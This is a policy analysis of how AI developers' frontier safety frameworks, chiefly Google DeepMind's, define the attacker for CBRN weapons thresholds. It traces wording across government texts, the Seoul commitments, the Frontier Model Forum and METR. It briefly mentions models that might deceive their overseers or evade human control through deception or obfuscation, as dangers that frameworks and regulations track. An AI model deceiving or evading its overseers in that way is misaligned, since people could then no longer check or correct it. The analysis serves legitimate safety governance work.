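*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explained that Google DeepMind staff had studied how a model could lead to severe harm and then worked out the minimum ability a model would need for each path. Google DeepMind considered these risks beyond the models of the time and expected the thresholds to change. It was already testing its models for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks but had not yet set thresholds for them.

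### From skill to resources

Version 2.0 had a single threshold for all four kinds of weapon. A model would reach that threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Google no longer distinguished between known and new threats.

It also left "low-resourced" undefined. The plain meaning is short of money, equipment or staff, but expertise could also count as a resource, which would make a low-resourced actor much like a novice. The Frontier Model Forum seems to have read it that way when it classed Google's threshold as "non-expert uplift". The company's later testing points to the plain meaning, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists the attacker's profile, resource level and equipment separately.

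Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced version 2.0, listed the main changes as recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for safeguards at release, and a first approach to models that might deceive their overseers. It did not mention the change from amateurs to low-resourced actors. Google explained in the framework's footnotes why it had dropped a threshold for autonomous models and changed its release safeguards, but about the weapons threshold it wrote only that it had "updated our CCLs [Critical Capability Levels] and underlying threat models".

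Other changes in version 2.0 suggest some possible reasons. The threshold now covered nuclear and radiological weapons, for which a lack of materials can be as great an obstacle as a lack of knowledge. Amateurs also disappeared from the hacking thresholds, where version 2.0 replaced one for helping an amateur carry out a severe cyberattack with one for cutting the cost of such an attack by a factor of ten or more. The company may have been moving towards measuring all kinds of attack by their cost. Version 2.0 was also the first to recommend a security level for each threshold, which is easier to justify if the threshold describes what an attacker can afford. These reasons are inferred, and Google has not confirmed them.

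Version 2.0 had no threshold for well-funded experts. Under the 2024 framework, a model that helped a well-funded team of virologists develop a dangerous new agent would have crossed the expert level. Anthropic added a tier for state programmes eight weeks after Google's change, and OpenAI kept its expert threshold at Critical, so Google became the only one of the three without an expert tier. Google called its remaining threshold "CBRN uplift 1" and said it might add higher levels, but it had not added one for CBRN by version 3.1.

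### Expected harm in reference scenarios

In version 3.0, Google extended the threshold to "low to medium resourced actors". It also replaced the mention of mass casualties with "additional expected harm at severe scale" in a set of reference scenarios, which the framework does not list. Version 3.1 has the same wording.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. As a made-up example, suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Suppose it also raises the chance of a cruder attack that would kill 50 people from 10% to 50%. Each change adds 20 expected deaths a year:

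> 100,000 × 0.0002 = 20
>
> 50 × 0.4 = 20

Only the first change counts towards the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but both count equally if it describes the expected total. The framework doesn't specify which, though the separate level Google later created for smaller attacks suggests that it describes the attack.

Google DeepMind chose its scenarios using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. To test a model, experts work through a scenario stage by stage and try to extract information that would help a specified attacker more than the internet alone would. The company combines the results with those of other tests to make an overall judgement.

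To explain this revision, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The Gemini 3 Pro report stated more specifically that Google DeepMind now assessed the additional harm a model might cause in the real world, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation".

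This addressed a weakness Google had acknowledged in version 2.0, when it described its thresholds as conservative and said it was unclear how far they would translate into real harm. But expected harm also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Google DeepMind calls its own estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little data. These estimates are harder for outsiders to check than tests of a model's answers, many of which they can repeat.

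The new method may also have made the threshold harder to reach. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert threshold under the old framework, but the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the new one. Google DeepMind describes the new framework as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Adding medium-resourced actors should have made the threshold easier to reach, since a model can now cross it by helping more kinds of people. Neither the announcement nor the report explains why the company added them.

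### A poor biologist and a rich group

To see what the changes did, imagine a biologist with a doctorate and no money, and a wealthy group with no scientific training. Both want to kill many people with a known biological agent.

| Version | Poor biologist | Wealthy untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| 2.0 | Covered | Not covered, if "resources" means money, equipment and staff |
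| 3.0 and 3.1 | Covered | Covered only if its resources count as medium |

Version 1.0 treated the biologist as an expert and counted help to experts only if the threat was new. Version 2.0 reversed the two cases. Version 3.0 brought back untrained groups with moderate funding. It would presumably still exclude a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo, but Google does not specify the funding limit.

Leaving out wealthy amateurs probably makes little difference. A model that can teach them biology can teach it to poorer people too, and would usually cross the threshold by doing so. The exception is advice useful only to someone with expensive equipment.

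Including the biologist matters more, because some models help only trained people. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save technically trained users time, but it helped less trained users minimally and sometimes hindered them. A stronger model with the same pattern might cross Google's threshold but not a novice threshold. But a biologist already knows many of the relevant procedures, so the gain over the baseline could be small.

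Google DeepMind still uses evidence about novices. When it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early results from a laboratory trial that measured how much chatbots, including an older Gemini model, helped novices compared with the internet alone. But the threshold also covers a trained biologist with no money, and a finding that chatbots helped novices little would be weaker evidence about someone like that.

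### Attackers too poor to steal the model

The choice of attacker also affects how strongly Google protects a model's weights from theft. Version 1.0 described five security levels but did not assign them to thresholds. In version 2.0, Google adopted RAND's scale, which matches security levels to increasingly capable thieves, and recommended level 2 for the CBRN threshold. It reasoned that a leak could be very damaging, but that low-resourced actors were "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat".

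In version 3.0, Google made the same argument about low to medium resourced actors. It judged them less of a threat than RAND's third category of attacker, which includes organised cybercrime groups and insiders.

The argument works only if the person who steals the model also builds the weapon. A criminal gang could steal the weights and publish them, and the poor biologist could then download a copy. Google recognises the danger of leaks, but its reasoning about who can steal a model does not cover this case. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, by contrast, required protection against theft by non-state attackers even though its threshold was based on novices. Google also allows itself weaker security if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

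In version 3.1, Google raised its recommendation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. Possible measures include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a team dedicated to insider risks, and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. But Google kept the sentence saying its attackers were unlikely to pose a threat at the level of RAND's third category. That is a reason not to raise security further, and it doesn't explain the increase. Google made the same increase for hacking and harmful manipulation, so it was probably more concerned about theft in general than changing its view of who builds weapons.

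Without an expert tier, Google has no weapons threshold that calls for protection against theft by states. It does recommend RAND's levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research, partly because thieves with enough computing power could use them to build more dangerous ones. A model that could help a government design a new pathogen would need only Level 2+ under the CBRN threshold, although a government is much better at stealing models than the attackers Google had in mind.

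### A lower tier for smaller attacks

A model reaches version 3.1's Tracked Capability Level for CBRN if its help creates a "material risk" of smaller attacks by the same actors. Google therefore extended its scale downwards to cover smaller harms, whereas OpenAI extended its own six weeks later to cover minor help to experts.

The crude attack that kills 50 people in the made-up example above probably belongs at this level. In its pre-release review, Google can consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Google recommends no particular security level for a model that has reached only the tracked level.

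Google added the new levels to "help us spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", according to an April 2026 update to the post by Flynn and colleagues. The main threshold already has its own alert threshold, so the new levels do more than give early warning of it. A model might help with a crude chemical attack but be useless for starting a pandemic.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a staff member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomed the tracked levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe. But it criticised Google for not explaining what separates significant harm from severe harm, and suggested that Google could better justify its choice of thresholds. The first criticism matters especially for CBRN because Google, unlike OpenAI, gives no number for severe harm. Google was nevertheless using both levels by October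 2026, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed a new model against each separately.

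## Did the companies take the non-expert wording from governments?

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that defined powerful AI models partly by their potential to help "non-experts" obtain weapons. OpenAI published its first novice threshold seven weeks later. Google DeepMind published a threshold for non-experts in May 2024, and Anthropic published one for people with basic technical training that October. This sequence suggests that the companies adopted a government standard.

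Dates are weak evidence of copying, though, because many people worried about untrained attackers in 2023. A distinctive phrase shared by two texts, a citation, or a statement by their writers would be much stronger evidence. Such evidence shows that governments copied from one another, and suggests that the White House copied from a paper partly written by company staff. It does not show that any of the three companies took its novice threshold from a government.

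### What governments wrote in 2023

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other companies made voluntary commitments, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to test new models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways in which AI can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The text does not specify whose barriers. OpenAI posted the same sentence in *Moving AI governance forward*, and the White House repeated the phrase in *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September version for a second group of companies.

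The British government published several papers in October, before hosting a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. One of them, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, predicted that AI would "almost certainly" go on lowering barriers for "less sophisticated threat actors". This prediction covered misuse in general, including hacking and disinformation. The paper was more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, reporting that experts disagreed about the size of the risk and that studies had not yet checked whether AI offered anything beyond a web search.

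A companion paper, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, described a different kind of attacker, "non-state violent actors". It predicted that AI could assemble knowledge for their attacks, including those with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also predicted that other barriers, such as equipment and tacit knowledge, would persist, but said that these had been falling and that AI could speed up their decline.

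Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the attacker in two ways. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" gave three examples of serious risk, including "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A later clause required companies to report any tests of whether their models made biological weapons easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use.

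### Three ideas that are easy to confuse

"Lower barriers to entry", "help to non-experts" and "help to non-state actors" are similar phrases that cover different people. Lower barriers could help a chemistry student working alone, a terrorist group with its own microbiologists, and a government starting its first weapons programme, because money, equipment and knowledge can each be a barrier. Of these three, only the student is a non-expert, while both the student and the terrorists are non-state actors.

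The companies that signed the July commitments had therefore not agreed to watch specifically for help to novices. A model that saved trained terrorists a lot of money would lower a barrier without helping anyone untrained. Britain's phrase "less sophisticated" is closer to "novice", but it could describe an attacker's resources as well as skill. Anthropic's first policy refers to "non-state attackers", which is closer to the reporting clause of Biden's order than to the order's definition, but Anthropic published the policy six weeks before the order.

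The non-expert clause also worked differently from a company's threshold. The duty to report applied without anyone having to find out whether a model helped novices. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies with such models had to tell the government about their training plans, security and test results. The order did not require particular safeguards for a model that helped non-experts, whereas an entry tier exists mainly to require them.

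The order resembles company practice in one detail. A model met the order's definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses. OpenAI's beta framework also scored models without safeguards, but Anthropic's red-teaming had already made this kind of test familiar earlier in 2023.

### How governments copied one another

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, released a code of conduct for AI developers on the same day as Biden's order, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* reuses the list of weapons activities from the July commitments, along with the comment that hacking abilities may also have defensive uses. Inflection AI, which had signed the commitments, confirmed the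 connection in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, which praised the code for building on the promises made at the White House.

The G7 added nuclear risks to the weapons sentence and specified that AI could lower barriers "including for non-state actors".

The same comma is missing from Recital 110, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024. EU legislators wrote there that "international approaches" had identified CBRN risks, including lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use". The missing comma and the reference to international approaches make it very likely that they took the wording from the G7 code. However, they left out the code's mention of non-state actors, so the recital again specifies no attacker.

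The copying is easy to see where officials reused a sentence in these texts. The companies' novice thresholds share no comparable wording with any of them.

### Where the order's "non-experts" may have come from

The closest match to the order's definition is in an academic paper. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments should set standards for the most capable models, require developers to report on them, and enforce the rules. One of their four examples of abilities dangerous enough to justify this was "allowing a non-expert to design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons".

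Biden's order contains similar examples.

| | Anderljung and colleagues | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helping a non-expert "design and synthesize" new biological or chemical weapons | Helping non-experts "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons |
| Hacking | "Unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "Powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| Loss of control | Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |

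The paper's fourth example, persuasive disinformation, is not in the order. The last row of the table is the best evidence of copying, because two writers would be unlikely to use "through means of deception" and "obfuscation" independently.

It is less certain who copied whom. Anderljung and colleagues first published the paper in July 2023, but the list quoted above is from a revision that appears to date from November, after Biden signed the order. If the July version had different wording, they could have borrowed the new wording from the White House. That seems less likely, since the list is part of their definition of a frontier model, which the rest of the paper depends on.

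If the order did draw on the paper, some of its language came partly from people at the companies it would regulate. The paper's 24 authors included several people from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. The authors and their employers did not necessarily agree with everything in the paper, so it does not establish a company position.

The paper also had little evidence about non-experts. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues cited a specialised drug-discovery program that had proposed toxic molecules and an AI agent connected to an automated laboratory. Researchers had run both experiments, so neither showed what an untrained person could do. The paper's example, a non-expert making a new weapon, is also more demanding than the companies' later entry tiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind included new weapons only in their expert thresholds.

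*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), an earlier paper on testing models, did not single out non-experts. It listed nine kinds of dangerous ability. Under "weapons acquisition", it included helping to assemble a biological weapon, giving usable instructions for one, and contributing to discoveries that make new weapons possible, without specifying whom the model helps.

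Shevlane and colleagues did explain why the user might matter. They observed that a model need not have every ability required for a disaster, because the user can supply some of them or hire people who can. This reasoning could have led developers to define thresholds by the user's training, but the paper did not propose doing so. The authors also noted that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail, which is a reason to doubt that skill is the only obstacle.

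### The companies' first uses

The timeline below puts the government texts and the two papers beside the companies' first descriptions of the attacker.

| Date | Text | Whom the model helps |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI, *GPT-4 System Card* | People and non-state actors without "formal scientific training" |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Not specified |
| July 2023, revised later | Anderljung and colleagues | A "non-expert" |
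| July 2023 | White House commitments | Not specified |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | "Non-state attackers" expected first |
| October 2023 | UK Government papers | "Less sophisticated threat actors" and "non-state violent actors" |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | "Non-experts" and, in another clause, "non-state actors" |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 code | Anyone, including "non-state actors" |
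| December 2023 | OpenAI, beta framework | People with basic training, among others |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | "Non-experts", with a separate level for experts |
| June 2024 | EU AI Act, recital 110 | Not specified |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | People "with basic technical backgrounds" |

OpenAI cannot have taken the idea from the order or the White House commitments, because it wrote about attackers without scientific training seven months before the order and four months before the commitments. Its beta framework later used an introductory biology course as an example of basic training, a detail that appears in none of the government texts.

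The commitments did affect OpenAI's testing. In an update for the British summit, OpenAI reported that it had tested its image generator DALL-E 3 "within the scope of our voluntary commitments" for visual information useful in making, acquiring or spreading CBRN weapons. This is direct evidence that governments influenced which product OpenAI tested and for which dangers, but it does not concern the attacker's skill.

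Only Google DeepMind used the same word as the order. It wrote "non-experts" in May 2024, more than six months after the order, and could have taken the term from there. But the word is common, and the rest of the threshold is different. Google DeepMind limited it to known biological threats, while the order covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon and did not distinguish known threats from new ones. The company also had a more direct source, since two of its employees had helped write the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the announcement of Google DeepMind's framework, had given feedback on that paper and co-written the one by Shevlane and colleagues.

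Anthropic changed its description of the attacker after the order, so the timing makes government influence more plausible in its case. In its October 2023 reply to the British government, Anthropic still gave "terrorists or state actors" as its example of people who might misuse a model to make biological weapons, and did not mention novices. A year later, it referred to people with basic technical backgrounds. That wording is closer to OpenAI's "basic training" than to the order's "non-experts", which could include people with no technical education. Anthropic also said it had drawn on conversations with other companies when choosing which dangers to cover. If it borrowed the idea, it more likely did so from a competitor than from the White House.

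### Britain's influence on the policies themselves

Governments may have done more to prompt the frameworks than to shape their wording. In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government published its own overview of good practice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the same day.

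The overview recommended much of what a frontier safety framework contains. It advised companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It also suggested lower "buffer" thresholds, so that companies would act before a model reached the most worrying level. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve the same purpose. But the overview's example of a threshold concerned cyberattacks and fraud, and its advice on thresholds did not describe a weapons attacker.

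British officials had also learned from the companies. They said the overview collected practices that some developers already used and others that researchers were considering, and they did not recommend any particular combination. Anthropic had published its policy five weeks earlier. In its reply, it welcomed Britain's support for the approach and said it had published the policy because it believed in such policies.

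### The same advisers on both sides

Companies and governments also consulted many of the same people. Seven people co-wrote both 2023 papers. Two of them, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge, appear in the acknowledgements of a paper on future AI risks that the UK Government published before the summit. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI appear there too. The panel that reviewed Britain's discussion paper included Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and William Isaac of Google DeepMind.

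The idea could have spread through such connections without anyone copying a document. However, they don't establish who first proposed a threshold for non-experts, or whether any of these people discussed it with officials. Someone acknowledged in a long government paper may have given only a single interview.

Governments and companies drew on the same experts and the same few studies, so their agreement that novices were the main concern counts for less than if they had studied the evidence separately. British officials recognised part of this problem, warning in the paper on future risks that commercial incentives were "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry told them.

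OpenAI acknowledged the influence of governments and researchers in 2026, but it did not give a source for the novice tier. It credited the general approach of its governance framework to METR, an organisation that tests AI models and had proposed responsible scaling policies. It also listed national and international standards and safety laws. These credits concern risk management as a whole.

### The law after the order

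President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Fifteen days later, Google replaced its threshold for non-experts with one for low-resourced actors. Only their timing connects the two events, and OpenAI moved in the opposite direction that April, when it made novices the only people named in its High threshold. The companies evidently did not need the order as a reason to keep or drop a novice tier.

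Later rules mostly avoid the word "non-expert". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers models that significantly lower barriers for "malicious actors" or significantly increase the impact of an attack. This resembles Sandbrink's distinction between wider access and a higher ceiling of harm. The term "malicious actors" describes intentions but not skill, so it can
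 include a student, a professor or a government.

The clearest borrowing by a company also comes from the Code. OpenAI wrote its 2026 governance framework partly to satisfy the Code, and the framework's description of CBRN risk repeats the Code's almost word for word, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". But OpenAI used that wording only in its general description of the risk. For the tier itself, it kept the novice threshold from its own *Preparedness Framework*, although it could easily have adopted the government's description of the attacker.

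California took another approach in Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. "Expert-level" describes the help, not the recipient, so a model that gave a trained virologist excellent advice but confused students could meet California's definition without reaching a novice threshold.

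The two standards overlap in practice because a novice usually needs something like an expert's advice to succeed, though some novices would be unable to follow it.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered serious harm from the creation or use of CBRN weapons and did not specify the attacker's training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them choose their own, so a company can keep a novice tier if it also addresses the law's wider risks.

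These laws cannot have inspired the first frameworks. Every company policy reviewed in the August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already used capability thresholds, and METR added the EU Code and the Californian law to its comparison only in December 2025. The federal proposals came later still. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that were still before Congress in early December.

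Britain has also largely left companies to word their own thresholds. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had defined a level of dangerous AI capability, including for CBRN weapons, at which it would act. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that no single body was responsible for such risks, including for defining thresholds for harm.

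## What part did the Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments play?

Britain pressed companies to set thresholds in May 2024, when it and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

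### What the companies promised in Seoul

In the full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They could define the thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

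The companies named no attacker and no type of weapon. A threshold about state programmes would have met the commitments as well as one about biology students. The UK government's press release mentioned only misuse by "bad actors".

The companies promised to publish an account of how they had decided on each threshold, with specific examples of intolerable situations, and to give their reasons if their approach changed. Over the next eleven months, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all changed whom their weapons thresholds covered, and none of them properly explained the change. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds. The commitments let companies withhold details that would increase risk. That exception could justify keeping a list of dangerous abilities secret, but it hardly justifies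 withholding the reason for basing a threshold on an attacker with a science degree.

A day after the companies made their promises, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union were more specific. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons. That passage does not mention states, nuclear weapons or radiological weapons.

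The ministers' wording probably comes more from arms control than from AI policy. They use the phrase "means of delivery," which also appears in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, and they cite that resolution in their next sentence. Since 2004 it has required states to keep weapons of mass destruction and their means of delivery from non-state actors. It applies to anyone acting without a state's authority, however much training they have.

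The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds before the French summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. The statement contains no threshold.

The Seoul commitments came too late to shape the first three frameworks, the third of which Google DeepMind had published four days earlier. They mattered more to companies without a framework. Signatories in that position had less than nine months to write one and no official guidance on which attacker to choose, so the three existing frameworks were the obvious models. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

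### A meeting place for the companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul commitments. The Forum's *Membership* page lists only these six companies, so xAI and most other Seoul signatories are not members.

The Forum is small. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each member company has one person on the board, and most board members work on policy. The Forum also manages a safety research fund, whose grants supported a 322-question test of how well models troubleshoot virology experiments.

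The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety group brings company staff together with outside specialists to discuss threats, tests, thresholds and safeguards. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page lists "common approaches to capability and risk thresholds" among the group's aims. In March 2025, the Forum's members also agreed to share information about dangerous abilities, including those related to CBRN weapons. The companies therefore had a place to align their thresholds and a stated intention to do so.

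### The "non-expert uplift" threshold

On 12 May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published an issue brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. The Forum compared its members' frameworks and concluded that their biological thresholds were typically "slight variations" on a single one. A model reaches this threshold if it significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources.

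The same three verbs appear in the appendix to Anthropic's 2024 policy, so the Forum probably took some of its wording from Anthropic.

The Forum also gave a looser version, in which the model meaningfully reduces the "expertise, resources, or time" that low-skilled attackers need. A model could meet that description by saving an untrained group money, even if the group learned little from it.

The Forum discussed five considerations for a threshold:

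- how much the model adds to what a person can do
- how large a gain counts as "significant"
- which baseline to use
- how skilled the attacker is
- whether the attack would work in practice

The Forum reported full consensus on only one point about the attacker's skill, "the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors". Several members also watched for models that could help people with doctorates, perhaps in small groups or state programmes, make a new or highly dangerous weapon. The Forum gave the example of a model that helps a trained biologist design experiments more efficiently, which could be critical if it led to a dangerous new pathogen.

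Companies could agree to measure help to low-skilled people without agreeing that such help should be the first trigger for safeguards. The Forum's appendix, for example, shows that Microsoft placed help to low-skilled attackers at its highest level. Google's threshold used the term "low-resourced" and did not mention skill, so the consensus included Google only if "low-resourced" meant "low-skilled".

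The Forum also used the two terms inconsistently. In a June 2025 report in its series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, it wrote that developers focus particularly on "less-resourced actors". Elsewhere in the report, its example was low-skilled people building chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced states could make. The appendix to the May brief makes the companies look more alike than they were, because it includes only thresholds "where there is key consensus" and leaves out several of Meta's scenarios.

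The Forum noted that Amazon and Meta addressed whether an attack would work in practice by requiring that a model's help produce reliable or consistent results. It advised developers to consider the protections at every step toward a weapon, including many unrelated to AI. Because information alone may not be enough to build a weapon, it recommended using the shared threshold mainly to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards. The Forum therefore treated novice uplift as a warning sign and did not claim that a model over the threshold would let novices build weapons.

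The Forum also recommended combining several kinds of evidence, though it could not say which combination would be enough. Some of the suggested evidence concerns expert ability, such as whether a model can predict the results of unpublished experiments or carry out research on its own. A model might do well on such tests and still be of little use to a beginner who cannot follow its advice. The Forum suggested assessing help to non-experts through trials that compare people working with and without a model.

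### Did the Forum cause the agreement?

All six companies had published their thresholds before the May 2025 brief described them, so the brief cannot have caused them. OpenAI had been writing about attackers without scientific training since March 2023, four months before the Forum existed.

The Forum's meetings are a more plausible influence. Anthropic began referring to people with basic STEM training in October 2024, two months before the Forum published its first biosafety brief, so any influence from the Forum must have come through conversations. Anthropic did list talks through the Forum among its inputs, but it was explaining which dangers it chose to prioritise, and the list does not show that anyone at the Forum proposed treating people with basic STEM training as the attacker.

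Google's change is evidence against the Forum having had a strong influence. Google had been a member from the start, but in February 2025 it changed its definition from non-experts to low-resourced actors. If the biosafety group was steering members towards a common definition, it did not succeed with Google.

The brief does not settle the matter. The Forum wrote that people from academia, industry and government took part in its discussions, but did not name them or report any disagreements.

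### METR's comparison and template

The evaluator METR gave companies another source of common wording. In August 2024, it published its first comparison of frontier safety frameworks, which placed excerpts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind side by side under eight headings. METR also linked the excerpts to the Seoul commitments, which made the comparison a convenient guide for a company drafting its first framework.

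The comparison was much less helpful for choosing an attacker. In it, Anthropic referred to non-state attackers, Google DeepMind had separate levels for amateurs and experts, and OpenAI used a four-level scale. In its own summary, METR warned of models that could help "novices or experts" create biological threats they could not otherwise make. By the March 2025 edition, Anthropic and Google had both changed their wording.

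METR also wrote a policy template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models are still behind the leaders. This version links to a paper from December 2024, so it probably came after the first comparison. The template has spaces for an explanation of each threshold and for examples of intolerable risk, both of which the Seoul signatories had promised to provide.

In the template's introduction, a model is dangerous if it enables a "nontechnical expert" to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon, or if it helps experts develop a "top-severity" one. "Nontechnical expert" is presumably a slip for someone without relevant expertise. METR left the threshold blank for the company to fill in.

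The suggested test is more specific. It compares how well "technical non-experts" do, with and without a model, on safe tasks that require skills similar to those for making weapons. A company that followed this example would test novices even if it had written a threshold about experts, so the template could have spread novice testing without requiring a novice tier. But it also suggested other tests, including questions that a model answers without human participants.

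Anthropic and OpenAI both credit METR for their general approach, but neither credits it for the choice of attacker.

### Is the consensus useful?

A shared threshold has practical advantages. If companies measure help to similar people, regulators can compare them more easily, and one expensive trial with beginners can inform decisions at several companies. Copying could also improve weak frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median.

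So far the agreement has not made test results easy to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that developers still use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

A consensus can also make an untested choice look settled. The Forum cited expert discussions and three publications to support its threshold. One of them, Sandbrink's 2023 paper, reported no experiments. The Forum did not compare the danger of helping many novices with that of helping a smaller number of trained people.

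The Seoul signatories had also promised to take account of "emerging best practice". A new developer can therefore justify a novice tier by citing the Forum's consensus, although that consensus largely reflects what the Forum's members had already chosen.

Ease of measurement may reinforce the choice of a novice threshold. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio called help to "super-experts" the most challenging of the hard cases it wanted to understand. Novices are easier to recruit, and a large improvement in their work is easier to see than a small one in the work of a leading virologist. This convenience does not show that novices pose the greater risk.

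The Forum described the consensus as "emerging", noted that thresholds for skilled attackers might also be important, and suggested that future work could examine other threats in more detail.

### Later work on experts and new weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists no later paper devoted to an expert threshold. The closest is *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026), which concerns AI agents that operate specialised biological software. In it, the Forum separated lower barriers to entry from a higher ceiling of harm, much as Sandbrink had done three years earlier. The Forum worried that agents could help sophisticated groups, including states, overcome practical bottlenecks and avoid detection. It discussed non-experts, experts and poorly controlled AI systems as separate concerns but set no threshold for any of them.

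The July brief also weakens the association of novices with known weapons alone. The Forum expects that some non-experts may use AI agents to adapt biological tools for work they could not otherwise do, including modifying or enhancing biological material. It cites a June 2026 RAND study that found AI agents could already carry out early steps in choosing and operating such tools.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's novice tiers cover only known weapons. A model that helped a beginner make a new but less destructive weapon might not reach either of their tiers on that basis, even though making such a weapon had previously required a specialist.

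## Do the frameworks of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also start with novices?

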